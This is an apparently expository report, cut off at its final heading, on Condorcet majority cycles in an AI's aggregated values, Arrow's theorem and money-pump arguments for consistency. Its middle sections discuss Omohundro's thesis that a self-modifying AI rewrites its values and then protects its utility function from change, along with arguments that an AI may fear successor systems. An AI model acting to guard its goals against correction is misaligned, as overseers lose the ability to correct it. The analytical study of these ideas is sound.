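# Majority-vote cycles in an AI's values: exploitation, self-modification and the choice of a consistent replacement

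## How majority voting produces cyclic values

A majority cycle is a chain of options in which each option beats the next by majority vote and the last beats the first. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet described these cycles in 1785, and many writers call them Condorcet cycles. They have been a subject of social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective verdict, ever since. An AI system that serves many people needs some way to combine what those people want, and majority voting is an obvious candidate. A system that adopts the results as its own preferences may end up with cyclic preferences.

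An AI might spend a fixed budget on behalf of 100 people. It can fund a clinic (policy A), a school (policy B) or a road (policy C), and between any two policies it prefers the one that more of the 100 people prefer. These people are its constituents, meaning the people, groups or separate values whose rankings it combines. Forty of them rank the policies A, B, C from best to worst; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B.

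### Counting the votes

| Vote | For the first | For the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 (the 40 and the 25) | 35 | 30 points |
| B against C | 75 (the 40 and the 35) | 25 | 50 points |
| C against A | 60 (the 35 and the 25) | 40 | 20 points |

The margin is the share of constituents who prefer the pair's first option minus the share who prefer the second. The three verdicts, A over B, B over C and C over A, together make up the majority relation.

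Each of the 100 people has a consistent ranking, but the majorities form a cycle because each is made up of different people. Only the 40 who rank A, B, C belong to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. These 40 also prefer A to C, but the other 60 outvote them. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the three majorities can total at most 200 votes, as they do here (65, 75 and 60). The three majorities therefore can't all exceed two thirds. In the textbook version of Condorcet's paradox, which has three equal groups, each majority is exactly two thirds.

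Whichever policy the AI chooses, a majority would prefer another. If it funds the clinic, 60 people would rather have the road; if it funds the road, 75 would rather have the school; if it funds the school, 65 would rather have the clinic. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, an option that beats or ties every other one head to head. Voting in rounds doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which two policies are compared first. If the first vote is between the clinic and the school, the clinic wins and then loses to the road. If it is between the school and the road, the clinic wins the final, and if it is between the road and the clinic, the school does. The policy left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) discusses this as path dependence, and the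 economist Kenneth Arrow later cited freedom from it as a reason to insist that collective preferences form an order.

Majority voting is very hard to fault as a way to choose between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes in votes. The last condition means that when voters switch towards an option, the result never moves against it, and if the result was a tie, that option now wins. Each row of the table therefore comes from the rule with the strongest justification for that choice, and the cycle appears only when the three rows are read together.

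### Who or what the constituents are

The arithmetic is the same whether or not the constituents are citizens. AI companies ask people to compare a language model's outputs, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, treat combining these people's judgments as a voting problem. In one of their worked examples, 23 voters rank three options, and the rankings produce a cycle with majorities of 12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8.

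The constituents can also be values inside one mind. Suppose an AI gives fairness a weight of 40, liberty 35 and welfare 25, and prefers whichever option has more weight behind it. If each value ranks the policies as one of the groups above does, the AI's preferences form the same cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that human preferences based on many criteria should be expected to form such cycles.

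He had tested the idea on 62 college students by asking them to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, A, B and C, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked A, B, C in intelligence; B, C, A in looks; and C, A, B in wealth. Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They were a minority, and their choices had no real consequences. But all seventeen cycled in the direction that follows from picking, in each pair, the partner who is better on two of the three criteria. If they had answered carelessly, some would have cycled in the opposite direction.

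### Any pattern of verdicts can occur

Majority preferences over a larger number of options can contain many cycles, not just an occasional cycle of three. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, McGarvey (1953) proved that for any pattern of pairwise verdicts, there is a set of voters, each with a consistent ranking, whose majorities produce it.

The construction adds two voters for each pair of options in which the first should win. One voter ranks the winner first, the loser second and the other options below them in some order. The other voter ranks those other options first, in the reverse order, followed by the winner and then the loser. Both voters prefer the winner to the loser, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Doing this for A over B, B over C and C over A takes six voters. Two have the ranking A, B, C, two have B, C, A and two have C, A, B, which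 is Condorcet's paradox again with each voter doubled.

The number of voters in this recipe grows with the number of pairs, and a small panel can't produce every pattern of majority preferences. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) report in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* that three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. Five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve options, but not every pattern on 22. Having few constituents therefore rules out some patterns, but only on large sets of options. Three constituents are enough to produce a cycle of three options, so having only a handful of values doesn't protect an AI from cycles.

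The size of the majorities is almost as unconstrained as their direction. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) records Debord's theorem that any assignment of margins to the pairs, counted in votes, can come from some electorate, provided the margins are all even or all odd (and all even if there are ties). With 100 voters who rank everything strictly, for example, every margin is even. Someone who knows only that an AI's preferences came from majority votes, with no limit on the number of voters, therefore knows almost nothing about their structure. McGarvey's result shows what majority votes can produce, but not how often real constituents produce cycles, which is an empirical question.

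### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer rule would avoid the problem at no cost. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, took up that question, starting from the same paradox with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options. He listed conditions that a good rule for combining rankings ought to meet and proved that no rule meets them all. In the form that later became standard there are five:

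- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer whatever the constituents' rankings happen to be. It can't refuse the 40-35-25 case as too awkward.
- Ordering: the answer is always a ranking from better to worse, possibly with ties, and never a circle or a ranking with gaps.
- Weak Pareto: if every constituent prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the verdict on A against B depends only on how the constituents rank A against B. What they think of C makes no difference to it.
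- Non-dictatorship: there is no single constituent whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

With three or more options and two or more constituents, these five conditions contradict one another. Rankings from the example illustrate Arrow's reasoning for two constituents. Suppose Ann ranks the policies A, B, C and Bob ranks them B, C, A. Both prefer B to C, so by weak Pareto the collective ranking must put B above C. They disagree about A against B and about A against C. The rule cannot call both disputed pairs ties, because B would then be level with A, and A with C, which would make B level with C instead of above it.

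The rule must therefore settle some disputed pair in one person's favour. Suppose it ranks A above B, as Ann does. Since B is above C, ordering requires A to be above C, and only Ann wanted that. By independence, this result can't depend on where anyone ranked B, so the rule ranks A above C whenever Ann does and Bob disagrees. Repeating the argument with different rankings shows that Ann gets her way on every other pair too, which makes her a dictator. If the rule had favoured Bob on the first pair, he would be the dictator.

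Pairwise majority voting handles any set of rankings, respects unanimity, compares one pair at a time and has no dictator, so it meets four of the five conditions. It gives up the fifth, ordering, which means that an AI with a majority relation for its values can have cycles in them. Giving up only part of ordering doesn't gain much. A rule could keep strict preference transitive but not ties, so that A ties with B and B ties with C, yet A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every such rule that meets the other conditions leaves power with an oligarchy, a group that decides whenever it is unanimous and in which each member can block any strict preference that goes against their own.

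Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that a method using only rankings should drop independence to avoid dictators, oligarchs and vetoes. This means letting opinions about C affect the verdict on A against B. Many rules do this, but three well-known ones give three different orders when applied to their 23 voters. This suggests that deciding to be consistent doesn't settle which consistent order to adopt.

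### Consistent preferences and utility functions

In this report, an agent's preferences are consistent if it can compare every pair of options and its preferences contain no cycle. All the options then fit into one ranking, with ties allowed. Arrow stated this as two axioms about the relation "at least as good as". Completeness requires that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent with consistent preferences can rank all its options once and then always choose the highest-ranked one available.

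A utility function gives each option a number, written u(A) for option A, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher number. Every consistent ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function. The order A, B, C fits the numbers 3, 2, 1 and also 100, 2, 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. The gaps between the numbers start to matter when the agent also has to rank gambles, in which options come about with given probabilities. The standard requirement is that the agent ranks gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, and its preferences over gambles are consistent exactly when they fit some utility function in this way.

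The majority relation in the example fits no utility function, even in the weak sense. The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a utility function u would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A). Together, these imply u(A) > u(A), which is impossible. Changing the sizes of the majorities doesn't help, because the contradiction depends only on which policy wins each vote. So we can't describe the AI as maximising anything over these three policies, since whichever one it chooses, it prefers another.

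Cyclic preferences differ from indifference, though people sometimes equate the two. An indifferent agent is consistent because it assigns A, B and C the same value. The cyclic AI strictly prefers one option in every pair, and at least 60 constituents support each preference.

Cyclic preferences also differ from incomplete ones. An agent's preferences are incomplete when it neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good. A unanimity rule, which ranks one option above another only if every constituent does, can produce incomplete preferences but never a cycle. In the example, it leaves every pair of policies unranked, because the 100 people don't all agree on any pair.

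A small fee shows the difference between being indifferent between two options and having no ranking of them. Suppose A-minus is option A after the AI has paid a small fee, so that every constituent ranks it below A. An AI that is indifferent between A and B must prefer B to A-minus, because A-minus is worse than something exactly as good as B. Under the unanimity rule, A-minus is worse than A but unranked against B, since 65 people would accept the fee to get the clinic and 35 would not. Majority voting ranks A-minus above B by 65 to 35, and it ranks every other pair too, counting an even split as a tie. It is therefore always complete, unlike the unanimity rule, but it can produce cycles, which the unanimity rule cannot.

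### Holding the majority relation as values

One ordinary way to use a vote raises none of these problems for the AI. People vote, somebody chooses a goal by whatever procedure they like, and the AI pursues that goal. The AI ends up with one consistent objective, even if the voting was cyclic and the procedure arbitrary.

In the usual method of training language models on human judgments, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, annotators pick the better of two outputs, and developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a function that gives each output a single number, and developers then train the language model to favor outputs with high numbers. Ranking outputs by number can't produce a cycle, so if the annotators' majority preferences form one, the reward model must contradict at least one majority, without anyone having decided which. This is fair to criticize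 (Conitzer and colleagues call this sort of aggregation "rather intransparent or flawed"), but the reward model's own ranking is consistent.

Another option is for the agent to return the decision to its constituents. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a purchasing agent choosing a holiday for Alice, Bob and Cory, whose majority votes form a cycle, and suggests that it may be better to tell them that their preferences can't be reconciled. This advice is sensible for a travel booking, but less useful when the constituents can't be reached or when doing nothing is one of the options they disagree about.

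The harder case is an AI that keeps the majority relation as its values. It prefers A to B because 65 of its constituents do, prefers C to A because 60 do, and has no further ranking behind these preferences. Social choice theorists don't normally have such an agent in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* points out that "social preference" is partly a term of art, and that using it doesn't commit anyone to the idea that groups have desires. A legislature with cyclic majorities may want nothing at all, but the AI acts on its majority relation. The relation guides its choices about budgets and, so far as the constituents have views on the matter, about its own future, including whether to go on having these preferences. Since the relation compares options only in pairs, it doesn't by itself determine what the AI does when all three policies are available.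 The AI needs a further rule for that, and the choice of rule matters a good deal.

This cycle raises three questions. Can someone exploit such an AI, for instance by charging it a small fee for each swap around the cycle? Would the AI make its preferences consistent if it recognized that they were cyclic? If so, which consistent preferences would it choose, given that every ranking of A, B and C conflicts with what a majority of its constituents prefer on at least one pair?

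## The view that cyclic values can be exploited and will be repaired

The best-known answer to these questions is that others can profit from an AI's cyclic values, and that a capable AI will notice this and get rid of those values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care, because AI systems of almost any kind tend to develop the same few drives. One is a drive to become rational in the economist's sense, which means that the system acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

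### Waste as a reason for repair

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will keep travelling, spending time and energy on every leg without ever ending up anywhere better by their own values. Anyone who notices the cycle can exploit it, but the traveller loses time and energy even if nobody does.

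Markets and natural selection tend to remove such weaknesses, but only those that some competitor is already exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own code could also look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Omohundro expects it to remove all of them, as long as this doesn't take too many resources, and to end up as an agent with a utility function. He also expects it to spell out its goals, because later versions of the AI will make their own changes, and these can serve its present goals only if it has stated those goals clearly.

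Majority cycles fit this account well. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational, and the AI with 100 constituents is a clear example, because each constituent has a consistent ranking. He also argues that an AI with a utility function will protect it from change, apart from a few unusual cases, since a different function would lead it to pursue different things. If he is right on both counts, the AI will repair its values once and then keep the result, so it matters a great deal which consistent order it adopts.

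In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asks what is wrong with a cycle, apart from its not fitting the economists' mathematics. He imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom but pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts free changes to onion and back to mushroom. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy (here, doing nothing) is strictly better.

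A series of ordinary-looking trades can also be inconsistent. In another of his examples, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, which is three apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges can explain all three trades.

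Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator trying to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If no single price per life fits his decisions, he could save more people by moving the money around (leaving aside projects too large for what remains of the budget). For an AI that spends a budget, this is the most persuasive part of the case, because inconsistency can lose lives rather than small sums of money, even if nobody tries to exploit it.

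Yudkowsky points out that three toppings can be ranked in six consistent orders, and that any of them would stop the diner from paying to return to the original pizza. The exploitation argument therefore doesn't show which pizza is best.

### The simple pump

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that ends with the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the AI has signed a contract for the clinic (A), and a broker who can reassign contracts offers it three swaps in turn. Each swap costs $100 from the budget, too little to change how anyone ranks the policies.

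| Swap | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic for road (A to C) | 60 | the 40 who rank the clinic first |
| Road for school (C to B) | 75 | the 25 who rank the road first |
| School for clinic (B to A) | 65 | the 35 who rank the school first |

The AI accepts all three swaps and ends up with the clinic it started with and $300 less. Every constituent voted for two of the three swaps, but all 100 rank the result below the starting point, so the majority relation does too. The loss therefore falls on people who have consistent rankings and agree that it is a loss, whereas a lone diner with odd tastes might not mind losing a penny.

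The AI could avoid being exploited by refusing on principle to pay for any swap. Johan Gustafsson rules this out in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another will give up something, perhaps very little, to get it.

How much the broker can charge depends on the voters in the majority who care least. The vote for the road over the clinic is 60 to 40, so the fee can rise until ten of those 60 decide the road is no longer worth it and the vote is tied. This is true even if the other 50 care far more than those ten, because every vote counts equally.

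Requiring larger majorities helps only with short cycles. The majorities in a cycle of three can't all exceed two thirds, so an AI that required more than that for every swap would be safe from this broker. But *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a cycle of 100 options, compared in 100 respects, in which each option beats the next by 99 to 1, so a broker could take an AI all the way round it despite such a requirement.

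### An agent that sees the pump coming

The broker's scheme works because the AI treats each offer as if it were the only one. In a 1986 passage that Rabinowicz quotes, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who sees where the offers lead can turn them down: "He need not act as if he wore blinders." If the AI doesn't know what is coming, its loss may be due to ignorance rather than to its preferences, since a better-informed trader can also take money from people whose preferences are consistent. A fair test therefore has to tell the AI the whole sequence of offers in advance.

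The AI can then use backward induction, which means working out its last choice first and reasoning back to the present. At the third swap, it would trade the school for the clinic, by 65 to 35. Taking the school at the second swap would therefore leave it with the clinic and three fees paid. Keeping the road would leave it with only one fee paid, and the road beats the clinic by 60 to 40, so it would keep the road. The first swap is therefore a choice between the road with one fee paid and the clinic with none, and the AI takes the road, again by 60 to 40.

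So the AI pays once and then stops, rather than rejecting the broker outright as Schick suggested it might. It never trades its way back to the policy it started with. Forty people get the policy they like least, which is an ordinary result of majority rule, and 60 get one they prefer to the policy they had.

Making a plan protects the AI only if it also predicts whether it will follow the plan. Gustafsson considers an agent that picks an acceptable outcome and pursues it without making that prediction. The agent would never plan to end up with A-minus, the clinic after a fee, because the clinic without the fee is better in every way. But it might well plan to reach the school and accept two swaps to get there. By then it can no longer keep the original clinic and has to choose between the school and A-minus. It prefers A-minus, so it pays the fee.

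### A broker who keeps asking

An agent that reasons by backward induction escapes the simple pump only because a refusal ends the dealing. Rabinowicz noticed this in 1997 and changed the set-up so that the broker repeats any offer the agent refuses. There are still only three offers. The broker offers the road while the AI holds the clinic, the school while it holds the road, and the clinic while it holds the school. He needs to charge only one fee, on the swap back to the clinic.

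Which option the AI ends up with now depends only on how many offers it accepts. It keeps A if it accepts none, and ends up with C after one, B after two and A-minus after three. A majority prefers the result of each swap to what the AI had before, favoring C over A by 60 to 40, B over C by 75 to 25, and A-minus over B by 65 to 35.

The AI will accept the last offer whatever has happened before, since no offers follow it. Knowing this, it sees that accepting the second offer adds one swap to the total, so it accepts that too. At the first offer, the choice is therefore between three swaps, which end in A-minus, and two, which end in B, and the vote is 65 to 35 for A-minus. The AI could have kept the clinic for free by refusing all three offers, but it can't count on doing so, because it knows that it would accept a later one. Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for cycles of any length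 and any number of offers, provided the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

The proof relies heavily on the AI's confidence in its own later choices. To decide about the first offer, the AI has to work out what would happen if it refused. The proof implies that refusing would be a mistake, so the AI must assume, without any obvious justification, that it would make no more mistakes after that one.

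Gustafsson shows how the argument can fail. Suppose the AI expects that it would later blunder and end up with C if it accepted the first offer, and that it would end up with B if it refused. Refusing is then correct, since B beats C. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, so the AI expects to blunder only after it has already made a mistake. These expectations are consistent, and an AI that holds them never pays.

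Rabinowicz replied in 2000 that, in a short series of offers, an agent firmly committed to backward induction could attribute a past error to chance. Dougherty answered in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) that this protects the argument only for agents with such firm confidence, and that two errors in a row would look like more than chance. He also said Rabinowicz made a slip about which choices can follow a mistake, but the sentence he quotes comes from Rabinowicz's discussion of the simple pump, where it is correct. The general worry about the persistent broker doesn't depend on that quotation.

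### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty's own money pump does not depend on predictions about later choices. The agent starts with one unit of each good, such as a clinic, a school and a road. The broker offers to exchange a clinic for a road, a road for a school, and a school for a clinic, and charges a fee at some point. If the agent prefers a road to a clinic however many of each it has, it does better to accept the first exchange whatever it does about the other two. The same reasoning applies to the other exchanges. The agent therefore accepts all three and ends up with what it started with, minus the fee.

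This requires strong assumptions about the agent's preferences. In the example, the AI would have to prefer two roads and a school to one of each facility, just because 60 people prefer a road to a clinic when they can have only one. Most people who want a clinic and a road don't want a second road instead of their only clinic. Dougherty acknowledges that his pump doesn't work on preferences of that sort, or on options that don't come in units. He also has to assume that accepting one exchange doesn't affect whether the agent accepts the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, doubt that he can guarantee this, since a bad decision now might make the agent less rational later.

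They also discuss a design by the philosopher John Cantwell that can be applied to an AI choosing among three policies. The AI may pick any policy for free, and a broker then offers to replace it, for a fee, with the policy that beats it. If the AI picks the school, it pays to change to the clinic; if it picks the clinic, it pays for the road; and if it picks the road, it pays for the school. In each case, it pays for a policy it could have picked for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz hesitate to call this exploitation, because the AI may still be better off than before it met the broker. But the fee is wasted, and waste is enough for Omohundro's argument.

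### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's own pump is simpler than all of these except the original, and it is the version that defenders of cyclic values have to answer. The broker first offers to let the AI keep the clinic for a fee, which looks absurd. If the AI pays, the dealing ends. If it declines, he offers to swap the clinic for the school at no charge, and if it accepts, the dealing ends. If it declines again, he makes a last offer, a free swap of the clinic for the road. The AI knows all of this from the start.

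Backward induction starts from the bottom of the sequence, so the table does too.

| Choice | If the AI accepts | If it declines | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | A, since no offers remain | 60 to 40 for C |
| 2 | B | C, because of choice 3 | 75 to 25 for B |
| 1 | A-minus | B, because of choice 2 | 65 to 35 for A-minus |

The AI pays the fee at choice 1 and keeps the clinic. It could have kept the clinic for free by refusing every offer, and all 100 constituents prefer that outcome.

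The 40 who rank the clinic first know that they would lose it to the school at the next vote, so they pay to protect it. The 25 who rank the road first would like to get as far as choice 3, but they know that the other 75 would stop at the school, which the 25 rank last, so they pay too. Only the 35 who rank the school first vote to go on. Each group understands the situation and does the best it can given how the others will vote, yet together they pay the broker a fee and get nothing for it.

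The pump needs weaker assumptions than the one from 2000 because every move that backward induction (BI) recommends also ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems BI-terminating. They need to assume only that the AI stays rational, and keeps trusting itself to be rational, as long as it hasn't made a mistake.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to decline at choice 1. The AI would then reach choice 2 without having made a mistake, so it could still trust itself. Suppose it were rational to decline there too. The AI would then reach choice 3, still without a mistake, and take C. But it prefers B to C, so declining at choice 2 can't have been rational. It would take B instead. The AI foresees this at choice 1, and it prefers A-minus to B, so declining at choice 1 can't have been rational either. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the AI would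 do after a mistake.

A similar proof fails for the persistent broker. To show that refusing his first offer is a mistake, we would have to know what happens if the AI accepts it. But accepting might be the mistake, and after a mistake the AI could end up with C, which is worse than the B it would get by refusing.

The fee can be large. If each preference survives a difference of one cent, however much the AI would already have paid, the broker can plan a list of more than a hundred million offers whose prices fall by one cent at a time. The first is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, and the AI accepts it. The broker never has to make the other offers, because the AI only needs to believe that they would come. With a real budget, the condition must fail at some point, since the 65 people who prefer the clinic to the school won't still prefer it once the fees have used up the money to build it.

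One might object that paying at choice 1 is sensible, because the AI can't make its later self refuse the other offers. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given the AI's preferences, but says he is criticizing those preferences. The AI can't keep the clinic for free because its preferences would lead it to trade the clinic away.

Another way to resist the argument is to treat A-minus as several options rather than one. The AI might generally prefer the clinic minus a fee to the school, but not when it could have kept the clinic for free. Gustafsson replies that if agents could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no pattern of choices would count as inconsistent. He allows a distinction between outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, and argues that it isn't rational to care about this one.

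Both proofs also assume that the AI judges each choice only by what it can still reach from that point. Decision rules that use memory or commitment don't satisfy this assumption, and they are the most promising option for an agent that wants to keep its cyclic values.

### From a possible loss to a predicted repair

The upfront pump shows that a cyclic AI will lose money on some sequence of offers, if it chooses in the way described. Omohundro's forecast is about how the AI will modify itself. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, by Bales, sets out this kind of argument, which starts from exploitation and concludes that advanced AI systems will behave as if maximising expected utility. The argument needs several further premises to reach that conclusion.

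Rabinowicz, who devised the first money pump that works on agents with foresight, doubts that exploitability proves cyclic preferences irrational. A preference can have good grounds even if it has bad consequences, and comparing options in several respects may give good grounds for a cycle. He compares an agent with cyclic preferences to a person who expects to be brainwashed. That person is right to distrust their future beliefs, yet a bookmaker can use the distrust to set up bets on which they are sure to lose. Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the agent doesn't expect its judgment to get worse.

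His other comparison is closer to an AI with constituents. A married couple share their property, and either can trade it. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while the husband prefers z to y. If they start with x, a trader can get the wife to pay to exchange x for y, the husband to pay to exchange y for z, and the wife to pay to exchange z for x. The couple then have x again but less money, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has acted irrationally.

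The AI's constituents are in much the same position as the couple. The AI itself is harder to excuse, because it makes all the decisions and can see the whole sequence. Rabinowicz would answer that one agent at different times can be as loosely connected as two spouses. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper, but Gustafsson argues in his book that cyclic preferences are irrational.

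The forecast could hold even if cyclic preferences aren't irrational, since an AI might drop a reasonable set of preferences simply because they were expensive. But the expense would have to be large enough to matter. The upfront pump requires a broker who could really deliver the school and the road, and an AI that believes he would offer them. Judged by expected value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $300 justifies spending 30 cents on a cure, while the same chance of losing a million dollars justifies $1,000. Omohundro's AI considers every possible weakness but removes them only if this isn't too expensive, so an AI that rarely trades with strangers might reasonably leave its cycle alone. Waste without a broker, like that of the traveller between Memphis and Chicago, is harder to avoid, but it arises only if the AI keeps reconsidering a decision after making it.

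The AI also has to find its cycles. This is easy with three policies, but 1,000 options make 499,500 pairs, and the AI may have to predict a long chain of consequences to know how its constituents would vote on a single pair. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He adds that people won't be able to spot the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much more intelligent than they are, so it will look consistent to them. Even if he is right, the AI may still have cycles it hasn't repaired.

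The AI must also consider itself worse off after the loss. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that these arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices can thwart. The AI in the example meets this condition, since it prefers A to A-minus by 100 votes to none.

An AI that wants to avoid a loss won't necessarily rewrite its own values. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, objects that a theorem about which agents can be exploited doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* raises the related doubt that Omohundro's argument presupposes an AI that is already somewhat rational. An AI that never examines its preferences won't start doing so because they are cyclic. Omohundro's later slides, Self-Aware Systems' *Minds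 Making Minds* (2011), are more cautious than the talk and label as a "Conjecture" the claim that self-improving minds converge on the best rational design for their computing resources.

An AI that does examine itself might still prefer another remedy. It could refuse to deal with brokers, or keep its preferences and change how it chooses. It might also be wary of what it would become. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems. He is writing about gains in ability, but a change of values raises a similar concern, since the AI's successor may act against some of what it now wants. Whether the loss from the pump is reason enough to accept that risk depends on the AI's present preferences, and can't be settled just by showing that the AI can be pumped.

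Repairing the cycle might not produce the utility maximiser that Omohundro predicts. The pumps described here target only cycles. To reach a utility function over gambles, Gustafsson needs separate arguments for completeness and for two further conditions on how agents rank gambles, independence and continuity. He thinks money pumps establish completeness and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the broader claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must be pursuing a dominated strategy.

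The pumps also don't determine what should replace the cycle. Any of the six orders of clinic, school and road would protect the AI from the broker. Three of them overrule one majority each, and the other three overrule two each.

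## The view that an agent can keep cyclic values and avoid exploitation

The upfront pump takes money from an AI that looks ahead and, at each offer, considers only what it can still get. Defenders of cyclic values argue that an agent can keep those values without losing money if its plans or past refusals can affect what it does now.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

The philosopher Ned McClennen defended a policy called resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent looks at every outcome it could reach, picks one it finds acceptable, and then makes whatever choices lead there. In the upfront pump, the AI can reach four outcomes: A-minus (the clinic after a fee), the school, the road, and the clinic for free. It would never pick A-minus when the free clinic is available. If it settles on the free clinic, it declines all three offers, including the last one, when 60 of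 its 100 constituents would rather have the road. The planner that set out for the school and then paid to get the clinic back wasn't resolute, because it chose afresh at every step.

Since every policy loses to another, the AI needs some way of picking an outcome. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can find some option worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if it can't. With a vicious cycle, a resolute agent has no plan to keep to. McClennen avoids the problem by assuming that every cycle is benign. *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's book, describes a rule that would make the AI's cycle benign. Under this rule, the AI drops an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. That removes A-minus, because A-minus beats only the school, and the free clinic beats both. The three policies survive, and the AI may plan for any of them.

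In Rabinowicz's account, McClennen holds that an agent keeps to its plan at the last offer because adopting the plan changes how it later evaluates its options. The AI starts out preferring the road to the clinic, commits itself to the clinic, and judges the clinic to be better by the time the road is on offer. Gustafsson thinks this concedes the money-pump argument. An agent that has to change its preferences to escape the pump has shown what was wrong with the old ones, and so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

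The AI could instead leave its preferences unchanged and act against them. Gustafsson calls that irrational, because an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so it has no further reason to follow the plan. The AI did have a reason to adopt the plan, since it would otherwise have paid a fee. By the last offer, it has already avoided the fee and only has to choose between the clinic and the road.

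A third possibility is that the AI makes itself unable to deviate from its plan. Gustafsson doubts that planning removes anyone's ability to change their mind. He adds that using a device to lock in choices would be an extra option, which the original problem didn't contain and which could have a price. Such a lock is easier to imagine in software than in a person, so its price matters. All 100 constituents would prefer whichever is cheaper, buying the lock or paying the broker's fee. A lock therefore limits the AI's loss to the price of the lock, and removes the loss only if it is free.

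Rabinowicz doesn't accept that resolute choice changes the problem, because the agent still has to make a new decision at each step of a plan: "a resolute agent is not a robot". He also denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He regards it as a kind of self-control, which varies between people, is greater over short periods than long ones, and can improve with training. His own proposal, "wise choice", has the agent consider only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them. If an AI can rely on itself to refuse the road, it counts the free clinic among its feasible outcomes; otherwise it doesn't, and may do best to pay. On this view, whether someone can exploit a cyclic AI depends on its self-control as well as its preferences.

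### Whether past choices may count

Resolute choice conflicts with the money-pump argument's premise that only the options an agent can still reach matter to its choice, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. An agent that satisfies this premise can still remember every offer and use what it remembers as evidence, for instance about whether the broker keeps his word, so the common complaint that it has no memory is a little unfair. But it can't treat having once turned something down as a reason in itself. *a confusion about preference orderings* makes a similar point about preferences, which is that the argument works only if the options are described coarsely enough that past trades don't influence what the agent now wants.

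If an AI takes its values from votes, its constituents decide whether the past matters. Suppose the AI announces that it will keep the clinic, and that eleven of the 60 people who prefer the road to the clinic care even more about the AI keeping its word. The vote at the last offer is then 51 to 49 for the clinic. The AI can foresee this, so it turns down the earlier offer of the school by 65 to 35, and before that it refuses to pay the fee by 100 to none. The money pump fails, although the three policies still form a cycle when people compare them without considering the promise.

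Gustafsson would say that the eleven are irrational. He argues that having made a decision is no reason to stick to it, and that an agent that hates being money-pumped as such is worrying about a sunk cost. He may be right about the eleven, but an AI that counts every vote equally would need a further principle to exclude votes cast for bad reasons. His objection applies better to a designer who gives the AI a concern for its own past when none of the constituents has one. The AI would then act on a value it didn't get from the people it serves.

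### Avoiding results it wouldn't have picked

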